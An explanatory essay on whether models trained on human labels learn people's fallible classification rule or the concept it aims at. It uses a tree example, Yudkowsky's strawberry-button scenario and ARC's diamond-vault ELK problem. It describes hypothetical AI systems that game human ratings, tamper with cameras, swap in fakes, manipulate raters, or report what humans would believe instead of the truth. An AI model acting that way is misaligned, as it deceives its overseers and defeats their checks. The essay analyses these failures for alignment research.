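# Do models trained on human data learn how people classify things, or what the things really are?

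## Human judgement and the concept it aims at

Machine learning models learn much of what they know from text, labels and ratings that people produced. People make mistakes in all three, and some of these mistakes follow a pattern. A model trained on this data could therefore learn the rule people actually use to decide what to call a tree, a lie or a good outcome, including the mistakes. Or it could learn the concept they are trying to apply.

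The difference matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. A model that has read a large share of human writing presumably contains concepts of harm, honesty and well-being, and a common hope is that engineers need only direct its behaviour at them. If the model holds a copy of human judgement instead, the same procedure yields things that people judge to be good, including convincing fakes. Leo Gao once held this hope, and in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) he uses an example about trees to explain why he dropped it.

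### The tree example

Suppose a person sorts objects into trees and non-trees by looking at them. She is good at it, but a fake can fool her if she does not know enough biology to tell it from a real tree. Gao gives a crude example in reply to a commenter, in which somebody cuts down a tree and replaces it with papier-mâché.

The *human classification algorithm* (h) is the process this person actually uses to classify things, including the ways it can be fooled. It uses only the evidence that reaches her, so two objects that look and feel the same to her get the same verdict, however different they are inside. The *idealised concept* (c) is what she is trying to pick out, and it depends on the object itself, whether or not she can perceive the relevant part. Both h and c classify an oak as a tree and a bicycle as not a tree, so a million photographs of ordinary oaks and bicycles would fit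 both equally well. Only objects like the papier-mâché replica, which h classifies as a tree and c does not, can show which of the two a model has learned.

A model can also learn a rule that matches neither human judgement nor the concept it aims at. If every tree in its photographs stands on grass, a rule that detects grass will score well, though no person sorts trees that way and nobody means "on grass" by "tree". A comment under the forum post *Communicating concepts in value learning* gives a hypothetical case in which engineers show an AI with superhuman building skills millions of acceptable burritos, along with millions of bad burritos and other objects, and ask for more things like the good ones. A burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside resembles the good examples more than the bad ones, because none of the examples contained such a robot. The AI's rule measures similarity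 between scanner readings, and it fails on things that nobody could build when the examples were collected. The poster replied that he would trust the system more if it had also watched what happens to people who eat burritos.

Shortcuts of this kind are possible because examples alone never determine a rule. Among the rules that fit, the learner adopts one that is easy for it to represent. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, imagines teaching concepts to an ancient Roman. A few gestures and some broken Latin would convey "horse", even though horses are complicated, but potassium-40, which is physically simple, would take a long course of lessons. This is because the Roman's brain already has a short code for the rule that sorts horses but needs a long one for the rule that sorts isotopes. A neural network also has shorter codes for some rules than for others,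 but they may not be the same rules as for the Roman.

### Prediction, labels and two kinds of error

A *predictor* is a model trained to assign high probability to data it has not yet seen, such as the next word of a text, the next frame from a camera, or the next label a person will give. Gao takes the word from research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The standard example in that research is a camera monitoring a diamond.

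Large language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. The model receives a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, repeated over an enormous quantity of text, reduce the average loss. The procedure does not mark sentences as true or mistaken. The task is also unfamiliar to people. In one common scheme, as Gao points out, four spellings of "tree" that differ only in capitals and spacing are four unrelated tokens, while the different meanings of the word have to share them.

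After pretraining, engineers fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples that people have labelled or rated. Steiner described a design with much the same division of work before today's assistants existed. One algorithm learns a model of the world from unlabelled data. A second learns from some labelled examples of good behaviour to classify states of that world model as good or not, and the AI then acts to bring about states that score as strongly good. According to Steiner, the concept the labels are meant to teach is a very small target, and many other hypotheses fit the labels about as well.

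Mistaken labels do less harm when the mistakes cancel out. A *random error* is one that nobody could predict from the case being labelled. Suppose eleven people label each photograph, and each person is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others and of what the picture shows. The majority is then wrong on about 3 photographs in 10,000. A model that learns from the individual labels will at best give an oak a 90% chance of the label "tree", but its most probable answer is still correct.

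A *systematic error* recurs in recognisable cases. If the photographs include a good replica, all eleven people call it a tree. A thousand more labellers would give the same wrong answer, and a predictor that gives "tree" a high probability here is predicting their labels well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about that item, the speaker who explains it dislikes the word "bias" because it suggests data that are roughly right and a little off. He thinks human ratings are in many situations nowhere near what people want. His claim is about the size of the errors, which is separate from whether a model can learn to predict them, since even a small error can be perfectly predictable.

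### Having a concept, answering with it, acting for it

People who ask whether a model "has" the concept of a tree may be asking whether it represents the concept, meaning that something inside it tracks the difference between trees and fakes. They may instead be asking whether the model uses that representation when it answers questions, or whether it acts to bring about trees rather than things that pass for them.

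A model can learn what a thing really is and still answer or act according to how people classify it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a papier-mâché tree will go soft in the rain. Something inside it distinguishes papier-mâché from wood. When asked whether the object is a tree, it may still answer yes, because the people who labelled its training data would have said yes. Even a model that answers correctly may order papier-mâché trees if its reward for greening a city depends on reports from inspectors who would mistake them for real ones.

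Gao illustrates the gap between representing something and answering questions about it by imagining a human in a room with a computer. The computer runs a molecule-by-molecule simulation to predict what a camera will see. If you ask the human what is actually going on, he understands the question, but that does not help much because he still has to find the answer in a simulation described only in terms of molecules. Gao adds that a model would not have learned to do this translation if training never required it. On this view, a model can fail to answer a question even if it understands the question and is not lying.

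The parties in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* disagree about the gap between representing a concept and acting on it. The explainer expects ordinary unlabelled training to be enough for an AI to organise some of its thinking around a roughly human concept of happiness, but he does not expect the AI's planning to aim at that concept. He thinks training that rewards high ratings would make the planning aim at the rating process. He says Yudkowsky would doubt even that the AI would learn the human concept. Finding "happiness" among a model's internal activations would therefore show only that the model represents the concept. Gao, when pressed by a commenter, said he was arguing against the claim that it is enough for human abstractions to be somewhere inside a superhuman AI.

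### What "actually a tree" could mean

All of this assumes that there is something the person is trying to pick out. Gao's proposal starts from the fact that people endorse some ways of improving their own understanding. The tree sorter, for example, could study a biology textbook. If her present rule is h₀, her rule after the textbook would be h₁, her rule after a botany degree h₂, and so on. The idealised concept is the limit of this series, which classifies each object the way the successive rules eventually settle on. Endorsement matters because a blow to the head or a clever salesman could also change her rule, and she would not count either as learning what a tree is.

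Gao then worries that the process in his definition may never settle, may settle on something that does not correspond to what is "actually" a tree, or may take an extremely long time because people are irrational about some things and have limited intelligence. He concludes that the concept may not be well defined.

Trees are a good test because their botany is surprising. *There's no such thing as a tree (phylogenetically)* (Eukaryote Writes Blog, 2021) explains that trees do not form a single branch of the plant family tree. Tree lineages are scattered across it among herbs, so either the common ancestor of the maple and the mulberry was not a tree, or the common ancestor of the stinging nettle and the strawberry was one. Wood evolved independently at least 38 times among the native plants of the Canary Islands alone. There is also no special set of tree genes. When researchers knocked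 out a couple of genes that control flowering in rock cress, a small herb, and changed the light to mimic summer, it grew a woody stem.

People who learn all this still have to decide how to use the word "tree", and they decide differently. Some botanical definitions include only woody plants that thicken by secondary growth, the outward growth that makes wood and bark. Broader ones include palms, tree ferns and even bananas. In the comments under the blog post, one reader insists that palms are not woody in the botanical sense, and another answers that they are obviously trees in a landscaper's sense, though neither has missed a fact. Two people who start with the same h₀ and study equally hard could well reach different verdicts on the palm, which is a mild form of the problem with convergence.

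The problem is mild because botanists of every school would still agree that a papier-mâché tree is not a tree. The limit can be unsettled for palms and bananas but settled for replicas, and the tree example depends only on replicas. Gao's doubt about whether the concept is well defined is a fair general warning, but it weakens his own example less than it first seems to.

His worry about settling on the wrong thing is harder to make sense of. If "actually a tree" means whatever a person would conclude after study they endorse, then that conclusion cannot be wrong. The worry makes sense only if there is some standard outside the person's own reflection, and philosophers of language have proposed a well-known one.

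### Words for things whose nature nobody knows yet

The candidate comes from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who developed it independently around 1970. The older view was that knowing a word's meaning is being in a certain psychological state, and that the meaning determines the word's *extension*, the set of things it is true of. Putnam argued in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) that these two claims cannot both be true, and expanded the argument in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975).

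Putnam asks the reader to imagine Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O. Its formula is long, so he abbreviates it to XYZ, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. In 1750, before chemistry could analyse either liquid, Oscar₁ on Earth and his counterpart Oscar₂ on Twin Earth may be exact duplicates, with the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue. Yet when Oscar₁ says "water" he refers to H₂O, and when Oscar₂ says it he refers to XYZ. The word's extension differs between them although their psychological states are the same, so something outside their heads must help to fix it.

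Putnam bases his explanation on how people teach such words. Someone points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water". She means that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as this, provided that the glass holds what her community usually calls water. If it turns out to hold gin, she withdraws the definition. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a theoretical question that may take an indefinite amount of research to answer, and later research can overturn the answer. An English speaker in 1750 who came across a bucket of XYZ might have called it water. By Putnam's account he would have been mistaken, although nobody at the time could have corrected him.

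In the terms of the tree example, his h accepts XYZ and his c rejects it. For words of this sort, the view also answers two of Gao's worries. If the word already referred to H₂O in 1750, it does not matter how long chemists took to discover what water is, or whether they ever would have. The view also makes clear how reflection could reach the wrong answer, since a community might permanently accept a false theory of its own water.

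Kripke (1972), in *Naming and Necessity*, reached a similar position starting from proper names. He argued that dictionary descriptions do not decide what is gold or what is a tiger. Iron pyrites looks like gold but is fool's gold. If explorers found animals that looked just like tigers but turned out to be reptiles, we would say they were not tigers, and Kripke thinks the word already worked this way before anyone had looked inside a tiger. Conversely, if an optical illusion had made blue gold look yellow all along, the newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that there is no gold.

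Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he relied on people who could tell. He called this the division of linguistic labour, in which everyone who cares about gold needs the word but only some people need to know the test. Even an ideal account of how one ordinary speaker sorts trees would therefore not reveal which trees "elm" refers to. A model that learns from a whole community's writing has more to go on than one fallible speaker's habits, because that writing includes the experts'. Learning from the whole community would not have helped with water in 1750, when there were no experts on it.

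The argument rests on intuitions about cases, and not everyone shares them. Teaching notes from the University of Washington mention the alternative reaction that XYZ is simply another form of water, though their author does not share it. Kripke also held that a kind's underlying nature belongs to it necessarily, so that nothing without atomic number 79 could have been gold. Putnam later distanced himself from that claim, and *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that he could not then keep his verdict on Twin Earth. The tree example needs only a weaker claim than Kripke's, that people use some words intending to defer to facts they do not yet have. People do this when they pay a jeweller to test whether a ring is gold.

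### Concepts without a single target

The view works best where the examples share a hidden nature, but often they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a *natural kind* as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not the interests and actions of people. Jade looks like a single natural kind but is two distinct minerals. Chemists before Lavoisier took phlogiston to be a real substance, but it does not exist. Some flowers that people call lilies do not belong to the genus *Lilium*. Kripke allowed for such discoveries. He says that it all depends on what we find, and that if the animals we call tigers had turned out to have nothing to do with one another, there would really be two kinds of tiger.

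Botanists found that trees belong to a great many lineages. Eukaryote Writes Blog suggests calling a tree a strategy, a way of life that plants keep evolving. A word can reasonably refer to a strategy, but we partly decide where its boundaries lie. Putnam himself used "tree" as an example of a word with many borderline cases, where even the line between the clear cases and the borderline ones is fuzzy. Kripke did not claim that every general word works like "tiger". He thought that "foolish", "fat" and "yellow" perhaps just express properties.

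The words that matter most for alignment, such as "happiness", look even less like "water" than "tree" does. The explainer in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* recalls from a psychology textbook that measures of happiness do not agree very well. How happy people say they are during an activity differs from how happy they remember being and how happy they expect to be. When he goes to a theme park, he spends 95% of the time in queues, but they make up perhaps 30% of his memory, which leaves it unclear whether he had a happy day.

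He distinguishes two ways in which a concept can be fuzzy. In the first, points on a graph form one cloud that thins out towards the edge. The edge is vague, but the cloud has a definite centre and spread, and there is no doubt which cloud the speaker means. In the second, there are several separate clouds and no fact about which one the speaker meant, so a model that settles on one of them has not given her what she wanted. If Alice wants a "flurgle" but does not know whether a flurgle is a chair, a petunia or a volcano, Bob does not satisfy her by handing over a petunia.

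The other party to the dialogue is unconvinced. He suspects that happiness is several tight clusters that together make a loose one, which would give a model something to learn. He also thinks that a very large number of examples could work without a precise target, as long as they set a boundary on every side that matters. He would accept a model that learned to count digital copies of people as happy, but would be horrified by one that counted empty bodies going through the motions of fun. The two cannot settle whether a trillion examples would exclude the empty bodies. The question is fair, since a person watching from outside might give both scenes the same label.

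Steiner found a similar difficulty by considering the word "heap". What people call a heap depends on the context, and nobody minds, because nobody wants to distil the true essence of heaps and build it into a machine. What people call good also depends on the context, but they think goodness does have an essence to be found. He came to doubt that there is always one thing a person "intended" by her examples. If he is right, then for some of the most important words the idealised concept is less definite than the human algorithm. A predictor can learn to forecast the number a visitor writes down when she rates her day at the theme park, even though there may be no fact about which kind of happiness she means.

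## The argument from predictive usefulness

There is more of a fact to learn about trees than about happiness, but Gao thinks that a predictor has more use for people's judgements even here. His argument in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* is brief, and it is easier to test when laid out in steps:

1. Training adjusts a model so that it predicts its data better.
2. When the data are people's judgements about which things are trees, the process that produced them is the human classification algorithm, h.
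3. Where h and the idealised concept c disagree about an object, the data contain h's verdict.
4. So a model that uses h to predict these judgements will do better than one that uses c, provided that the data include objects on which the two disagree and that the model is able to learn h.

Gao expects a model to learn h because h predicts how people act around things that look like trees to them. Someone who mistakes a replica for an oak may water it, or write online that the park has a fine old oak. Knowing that the replica is papier-mâché does not help predict either action unless one also knows that the person has not noticed.

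### The strawberry and the button

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the same problem seven years before Gao in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), an entry on the website Arbital. He imagines engineers who want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what they mean, one person (User1) places various objects on the pedestal, and a second (User2) provides the labels by pressing a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry there.

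Each label comes at the end of a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, and User2 sees it, judges it to be a strawberry, and presses the button. The engineers intend the label to refer to the strawberry, but the AI receives only the button press. Several concepts would separate presses from non-presses about equally well, including things that come from strawberry farms, things that make User2 think of a strawberry, and any chain of events that ends with something pushing the button.

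Yudkowsky's central claim is that concepts nearer the end of the chain fit the labels better, so long as the AI is smart enough to understand that part of the chain. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel on the control-room floor and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither facts about strawberries or farms nor User2's opinion of the scarf would explain that label. To predict it, a model would have to take the banana peel into account. A concept of "events that push the button" also covers strawberries, because they usually make User2 press it, but a concept of strawberries does not cover slips or plastic fruit.

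The strawberry corresponds to c in the tree example, and User2's judgement of it corresponds to h. The banana peel comes later in the chain than both. The argument therefore favours whatever produced the label, which includes predictable slips of the finger as well as human judgement. Adding a third person with an override button, who corrects User2 when a fake fools her, does not help much. Yudkowsky points out that the AI could model and manipulate that person too.

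The argument applies only if the AI is smart enough, so the trouble might appear late. During development, an AI that understands fruit but not people would do best with a concept of strawberries. Later it might learn enough psychology for a concept of User2's reactions to fit the labels better. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, the person questioning the explainer hopes that this order works in our favour. He imagines an AI that receives bad ratings for stabbing people, shooting them and freezing them in carbonite, and generalises that it is very bad to violate anyone's bodily autonomy. This idea seems to him easier to learn than a detailed model of the rating process, so the AI might learn it first. He then notices that his hope requires the AI to generalise far enough to reach the rule about autonomy, but not as far as a rule about pleasing the raters.

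Yudkowsky does not think the problem is hopeless, but he finds difficulties with the obvious remedies. One is to have the AI find out which concept the engineers meant. If it did this by experiment, it might build a plastic strawberry and show it to User2, who would press the button, confirming that plastic strawberries count. If the AI pressed the button itself, the result would be equally encouraging. He therefore suggests that the AI would have to describe the alternatives to people, in words or in detailed views of a hypothetical case.

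Another remedy is to forbid the AI from explaining the labels through User2's psychology. Yudkowsky worries that the AI would still model her psychology, but as a very complicated "property of the strawberry" that matches what fools her. He suggests several possible defences, such as capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it well enough.

### From fruit to human ratings

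Yudkowsky later made the claim about human feedback in general, in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of dangers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that because raters' errors are predictable rather than random, a model that learns their feedback accurately learns an inaccurate description of human preferences. In his view, the explanation that best predicts people's answers is a psychological one, which correctly forecasts that they will give higher scores to cases that cause them to make mistakes.

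He calls this a fact about the environment and not about the optimiser, meaning that no choice of learning algorithm changes which explanation predicts best. This seems right, but learning algorithms do not always find the best explanation. A network might stop at a simpler rule that predicts nearly as well, or its training data might lack the cases that would distinguish that rule from the best explanation. Item 20 describes what an ideal predictor of human ratings would use, but experiments are needed to find out what a particular network learns in a given amount of training.

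### The example in bits

We can calculate how much predictive accuracy is at stake. Suppose there are 10,000 objects, including 5,000 trees, 100 replicas of trees and 4,900 other things such as bicycles. The labeller mistakes 90 of the replicas for trees and makes no other errors, so she calls 5,090 objects trees. Suppose also that the model receives more detail about each object than she can use, such as a magnified view of the bark. If real trees and good replicas looked the same to the model too, it could not apply c to these objects.

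*Log loss* is the same measure as in pretraining, applied to labels instead of tokens. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, and a probability of one half for the correct label gives a loss of 1 bit. The total loss over all the objects is about the number of bits an ideal code would need to send the labels to someone who has the same objects and the same model. Such a code uses short messages for labels the model gives a high probability and long messages for the rest.

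A model of the labeller's exact rule gives a probability of 1 to every label, and its total loss is 0 bits.

A model of true trees predicts that she will reject the 90 good replicas, but she accepts them. If it gave those labels a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite, so it must assign some probability to being wrong. The error rate that minimises its loss is the actual one, 90 in 10,000 or 0.9%. Each of the 90 wrong predictions then adds about 6.8 bits to the loss, or 612 in all. The 9,910 correct predictions add about 0.013 bits each, or 129 in all, because the model gave those labels a probability of 99.1% rather than 100%. The total is about 741 bits.

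The labeller's rule may, however, be more complicated. The *description length* of a rule is the number of bits needed to write it in some fixed language. One standard way to model a preference for simple rules is to suppose that the learner minimises the rule's description length plus the log loss, in bits, that remains under the rule. Such a learner chooses the labeller's rule unless that rule takes over 741 bits more to describe than the rule for true trees. In plain text, 741 bits is only about 93 characters, or one short sentence.

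Her rule may not be the longer one anyway. "Whatever looks like a tree to her" may require a good deal of human psychology, but "whatever is a tree" requires enough botany and knowledge of materials to exclude papier-mâché trees.

The figure of 741 bits also depends on a rather crude assumption, which is that the labeller is equally likely to make a mistake about any object. A model of true trees can reduce its loss by learning where her mistakes fall:

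| Rule the model uses to predict the labels | Total log loss |
|---|---|
| The labeller's exact rule | 0 bits |
| True trees, with a 0.9% chance of a mistake on every object | about 741 bits |
| True trees, with mistakes only on things that are not trees (1.8% of them) | about 650 bits |
| True trees, with the added fact that she accepts 90% of replicas | about 47 bits |

A model with the true concept and one rough fact about the labeller therefore comes within 47 bits of a perfect score. If it also learns exactly which replicas fool her, its loss falls to zero, because her rule is "real trees and good replicas". So a model could calculate h by working out c and then adding her mistakes, which means it may contain c even though h predicts the labels best.

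The calculation also shows why it matters that human errors are, in Yudkowsky's words, "compactly describable". Suppose the labeller had made 90 mistakes on objects scattered at random. A model could predict them all by storing a list of the 90 objects, but the list would take about 736 bits, which would save almost nothing. The best rule would then be the true concept of a tree, with a 0.9% error rate, and the labeller's mistakes would have done no lasting harm. Her actual rule beats the true concept because a few words about good replicas can replace the list.

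More data makes the advantage larger, because a rule is described only once while the loss grows with every label. With 100,000 objects in the same proportions, the model of true trees would lose about 7,410 bits. Each mistake is more surprising when replicas are rarer, so if the same 90 mistakes fell among a million objects, the model would still lose about 1,339 bits.

### When the labeller never meets a good fake

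If we remove the 100 replicas, the two rules agree on all 9,900 remaining objects and both have a loss of 0 bits. Predictive accuracy then gives no reason to prefer either rule, so which one the model learns depends on whatever else the training procedure favours, such as shorter rules. The same is true if we keep only the 10 bad replicas, because h and c both reject them.

Gao's argument rests mainly on the fact that the human algorithm can be fooled. When a commenter suggested that live human feedback would teach a model how human concepts correspond to the real world, Gao replied that the person giving the feedback could still be fooled in the same way. But the argument from prediction also requires that people were actually fooled by fakes while producing the training data.

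Engineers cannot assume there will be no good fakes. Yudkowsky notes that deceptive objects might slip into the training cases, or that the AI might generate them itself when it queries the person labeling the cases. The live feedback the commenter had in mind could make fakes more common, since the model would produce many of the things that people judge. The size of the effect will therefore vary a great deal with the concept and the source of the data. Papier-mâché trees are rare, but much of what people write about medicine or history repeats common mistakes.

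### When the data include what happened next

A model usually has to predict more than labels. Suppose that for each of the 5,090 objects the labeller called a tree, the data also include what it later turned out to be, perhaps because somebody cut it down. Of these, 5,000 were trees and 90 were replicas.

A model with only the labeller's rule cannot tell the replicas from the trees. The best it can do is give each object a 1.8% chance of being a replica, which leaves a total loss of about 653 bits on the outcomes. A model that distinguishes all the replicas from the trees has a loss of 0. Telling them apart therefore reduces the loss by up to about 653 bits, or less if the magnified view of the bark leaves some cases in doubt. This is close to the reduction from knowing the labeller's mistakes when only her labels counted. A model that has to predict both the labels and the outcomes does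 best if it represents both h and c, unless the second rule takes more bits to describe than it saves.

Gao accepts the general point. He expects a model that predicts future camera frames to learn any facts that help it predict, including some that people do not understand. People could not have taught it those facts through labels, because they would not have known the right labels. He imagines a superhuman model in which most of the network works out its best guess about what will happen in the world. Another part might use more human terms to predict people, or the main part might be capable enough to predict them on its own.

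Either version of this model contains much more than a copy of human judgement, but Gao doubts that representing "actually a tree" would be useful to the model. He says that a sizeable part of his remaining optimism comes from the chance that it would be, or that the concept would be easy to map from whatever the model does represent.

Ordinary text also contains outcomes that the writers didn't decide, such as football scores, election results and experimental measurements. A model that had learned how these outcomes come about would predict the text better than one that had learned only what the writers believed beforehand. A model trained on human writing therefore isn't necessarily limited to learning what people think.

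However, outcomes usually reach the data through somebody's judgement. When a forester writes that an object turned out to be papier-mâché, she is applying her own classification rule with better evidence, and a better replica would fool her too. Her notes would move a model from the first labeller's rule to a more educated one. That is progress along the series by which Gao defines the idealised concept, but it does not reach the end of the series. A video of the object going soft in the rain does not depend on anyone's judgement in this way.

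Some concepts also have no obvious counterpart to the rain. If everyone mistakenly rates an outcome as good, there may be no later event that reveals the mistake to the model. Item 21 of MIRI's list makes a related contrast between beliefs and goals. Training corrects a false belief because the belief leads to wrong predictions, but it does not correct a goal that matches the intended one in training and differs from it elsewhere. Even very good data about outcomes might therefore improve what a model represents without changing what it tries to achieve.

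### The job of predicting labels

The premises support only the claim that, if the data contain systematic errors and a model can learn them, h predicts human judgements better than c. They do not show what other rules the model may have learned to predict other things, or which of its rules the model uses when it answers a question or acts.

The explainer in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* says that item 20 alone is compatible with a world in which engineers train an AI on labelled examples of happy and unhappy people, ask it for more happy people, and get them. The item concerns what happens if an AI optimises hard for the ratings people assign. Whether training would produce such an AI is a separate question. He expects that it would, for a reason that resembles the argument from prediction. In any training case where a high rating and real happiness diverge, an AI that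 pursues the rating receives more reward.

If an AI did optimise for the labels, it could go wrong even though most of them are right. In the example, h and c agree on 99.1% of the objects but disagree on 90% of the replicas. An AI that looked for the easiest thing to make that the labeller would call a tree would soon be making replicas, and the 99.1% figure would no longer apply to the objects it was dealing with. The explainer's general rule is that an approximate measure is safe to optimise if it is approximately right everywhere.

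The other party was not sure that this covers every case. At 20, he made it his goal to read as many pages a day as possible, and he predictably moved to lighter books. Page count seemed to him an ordinary imperfect measure. He did not think it had failed only in some unfamiliar region, as the explainer's view implied. He did agree that the dangerous cases are those in which the measure diverges widely from what people want.

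### A hidden variable named "tree"

An engineer might try to avoid the problem by building the distinction into the model. She could give each object a variable T for whether it really is a tree, and add a component that predicts the labeller's verdict from T, allowing for mistakes. She would train the whole model to predict the labels, then discard the added component and keep T.

Steinhardt explains in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* why this can fail. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses but the data do not contain. For example, economists infer shoppers' preferences from their purchases, and engineers might infer an expert driver's values from her driving. A model can predict the purchases or the driving very well and still infer the wrong preferences or values.

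Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data, and mis-specified if no setting does. If a model is well-specified, then with enough data and under some technical conditions, the setting that predicts best is also the right one, and the model's probabilities for the latent variable are correct. A straight line is a mis-specified model of a curve. If you fit it to one stretch of the curve, it may predict that stretch quite well, but another stretch would have given a different line, and neither line is useful far from where you fitted it. This differs from overfitting, which happens when there are too few data for the complexity of the model, because a mis-specified model can go wrong however much data it has.

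Steinhardt's example is a model that infers shoppers' preferences from the drinks they buy. Shoppers want cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. The model may then attribute the preference to something else that happened to vary with the weather, or it may become less certain about what everyone wants. It may also assign the drinks more similar values, so that chance can account for more of the choices. Steinhardt expects a mixture of these effects in practice, which would lead to systematically wrong conclusions about the shoppers. He says it is a "notational sleight of hand" to call a variable in the model a utility function and assume that it therefore is one.

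The engineer's tree model goes wrong in this way if it assumes that the labeller is equally likely to make a mistake about any object. If T picks out the real trees, the total loss is 741 bits. If T picks out everything she calls a tree, and the error rate is zero, the loss is 0. Because training minimises loss, the variable that the engineer named "really a tree" will contain the labeller's rule, which counts replicas as trees.

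Letting the labeller's mistakes depend on the object removes this penalty but does not solve the problem. In one setting of the model, T picks out real trees and good replicas fool her; in another, T picks out whatever looks like a tree and she never makes a mistake. Both settings predict every label with certainty. A comment on Steinhardt's post suggests that the trouble may lie in data that are plentiful but not rich enough to identify the latent variable, and that this happens only when a model is mis-specified. Here it happens in a model that is well-specified by Steinhardt's definition. The technical condition that fails, which he leaves aside, is that different settings must predict different data.

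Steinhardt proposes a more demanding test of a latent variable, which is whether it leads to good predictions across many situations that could have arisen, including ones unlike the training data. A version of T that picks out whatever looks like a tree would fail this test once someone cut into the objects. One commenter thinks a sufficiently capable AI would not get stuck with a bad model, because it would notice a poor fit, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, and try alternatives until one seemed well-specified. Another wonders whether a well-specified model of a human is possible without modelling every neuron in the brain. Steinhardt admits that it is less clear how to train a model to pass his test, because engineers usually have no data from situations that did not arise.

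## Which rule training prefers when the labels contain no mistakes

Engineers can try to keep mistakes out of the labels by asking only questions that people answer reliably. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this the naive training strategy in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He imagines an AI that learns to make money for its owner and is also trained to answer questions about the world, using examples that people can get right on their own. If the AI infers from a month of talks between executives that two companies will merge, and buys a stock for that reason, the owner would like it to tell her about the merger and the talks.

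Two policies would score well on these examples. The AI could report what it believes, which Christiano calls the intended policy. It could instead follow the instrumental policy and give whatever answer gets a low loss, for instance by predicting what a person would say. The policies differ on questions that people could not have answered by themselves, which are the ones the owner most needs help with. Christiano gives two reasons why training might find the instrumental policy. First, it would get a lower loss than the intended policy if any predictable errors were left in the examples. Second, an AI that already has to predict people for its main task could reuse that ability, but it might have to build new machinery to put its own thoughts into words.

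Many of the machine learning researchers Christiano had talked to were optimistic that smart enough models would report their beliefs honestly. A commenter on *experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* shares a limited version of this hope, finding it more plausible that a mapping from a model's internal symbols to ordinary language would carry over from easy cases to hard ones than that correct decisions would. But many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. Christiano wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

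### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes such a case in detail. People often call the problem ELK.

An AI guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery. The AI's predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The AI then searches for actions that lead to a video people will like.

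Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Such a sequence might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it always shows a diamond. People would approve the predicted video because it looks right. More cameras would make tampering harder, but this might stop working once the AI's plans are sophisticated enough. Christiano and colleagues also think it would be dangerous to rely on adding more sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI.

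They would prefer to ask the predictor. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, it must in some way have taken the tampering into account. The question is also simple. People understand what it means for a diamond to be missing, so they don't face the difficulty of deciding what counts as a happy day.

The engineers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's calculations about what is going on and learns to answer questions in ordinary language. They train it on scenes where a weak AI runs the vault. This AI may tamper with the sensors, but so clumsily that people can always tell what happened.

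### Two reporters with the same score

To make the example precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of quantities with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the early footage and the actions, the predictor calculates the probability of each value of every other quantity, including the later footage. The people who label the scenes also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs contains different quantities.

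The *direct translator* is a reporter that works out the human quantities from the predictor's quantities. For example, the predictor might have one quantity for every point in space, recording what is there. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the points where the diamond is and reports which of these places they are in.

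The *human simulator* answers by reasoning as a person would who saw only the actions and the footage, including the footage that the predictor expects. It uses nothing else that the predictor has worked out.

| Scene | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "safe" | "safe" | "safe" |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | "gone" | "gone" | "gone" |
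| A thief leaves a fake that nobody could detect | not in the training data | "gone" | "safe" |

In every training scene, the people can tell what happened, so their beliefs are true. The translator, which outputs what is true, and the simulator, which outputs what people believe, therefore both give the correct label. If they are fully confident, both have a loss of 0, as the two tree rules did without the replicas. In terms of the tree example, the simulator applies the human classification algorithm h, and the translator applies the idealised concept c as far as the predictor's knowledge allows.

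Now suppose that a good fake fooled the labeller in one of 10,000 scenes. The simulator predicts her mistake, so its loss is still 0. The translator answers "gone", although she wrote "safe". If it assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a wrong label in each scene, its total loss is about 15 bits.

Fifteen bits is a small loss compared with the 741 bits in the tree example, but it is enough to break a tie. Christiano and colleagues say that the learning process would prefer the simulator if the human ever made a mistake. This is true only if the two reporters are otherwise tied. A training procedure that favoured the translator by 100 bits for some other reason, such as a shorter description, would still favour it after one mistake. Ten mistakes would penalize the translator by about 114 bits and reverse the preference. Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside because the tie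 is worrying enough without them.

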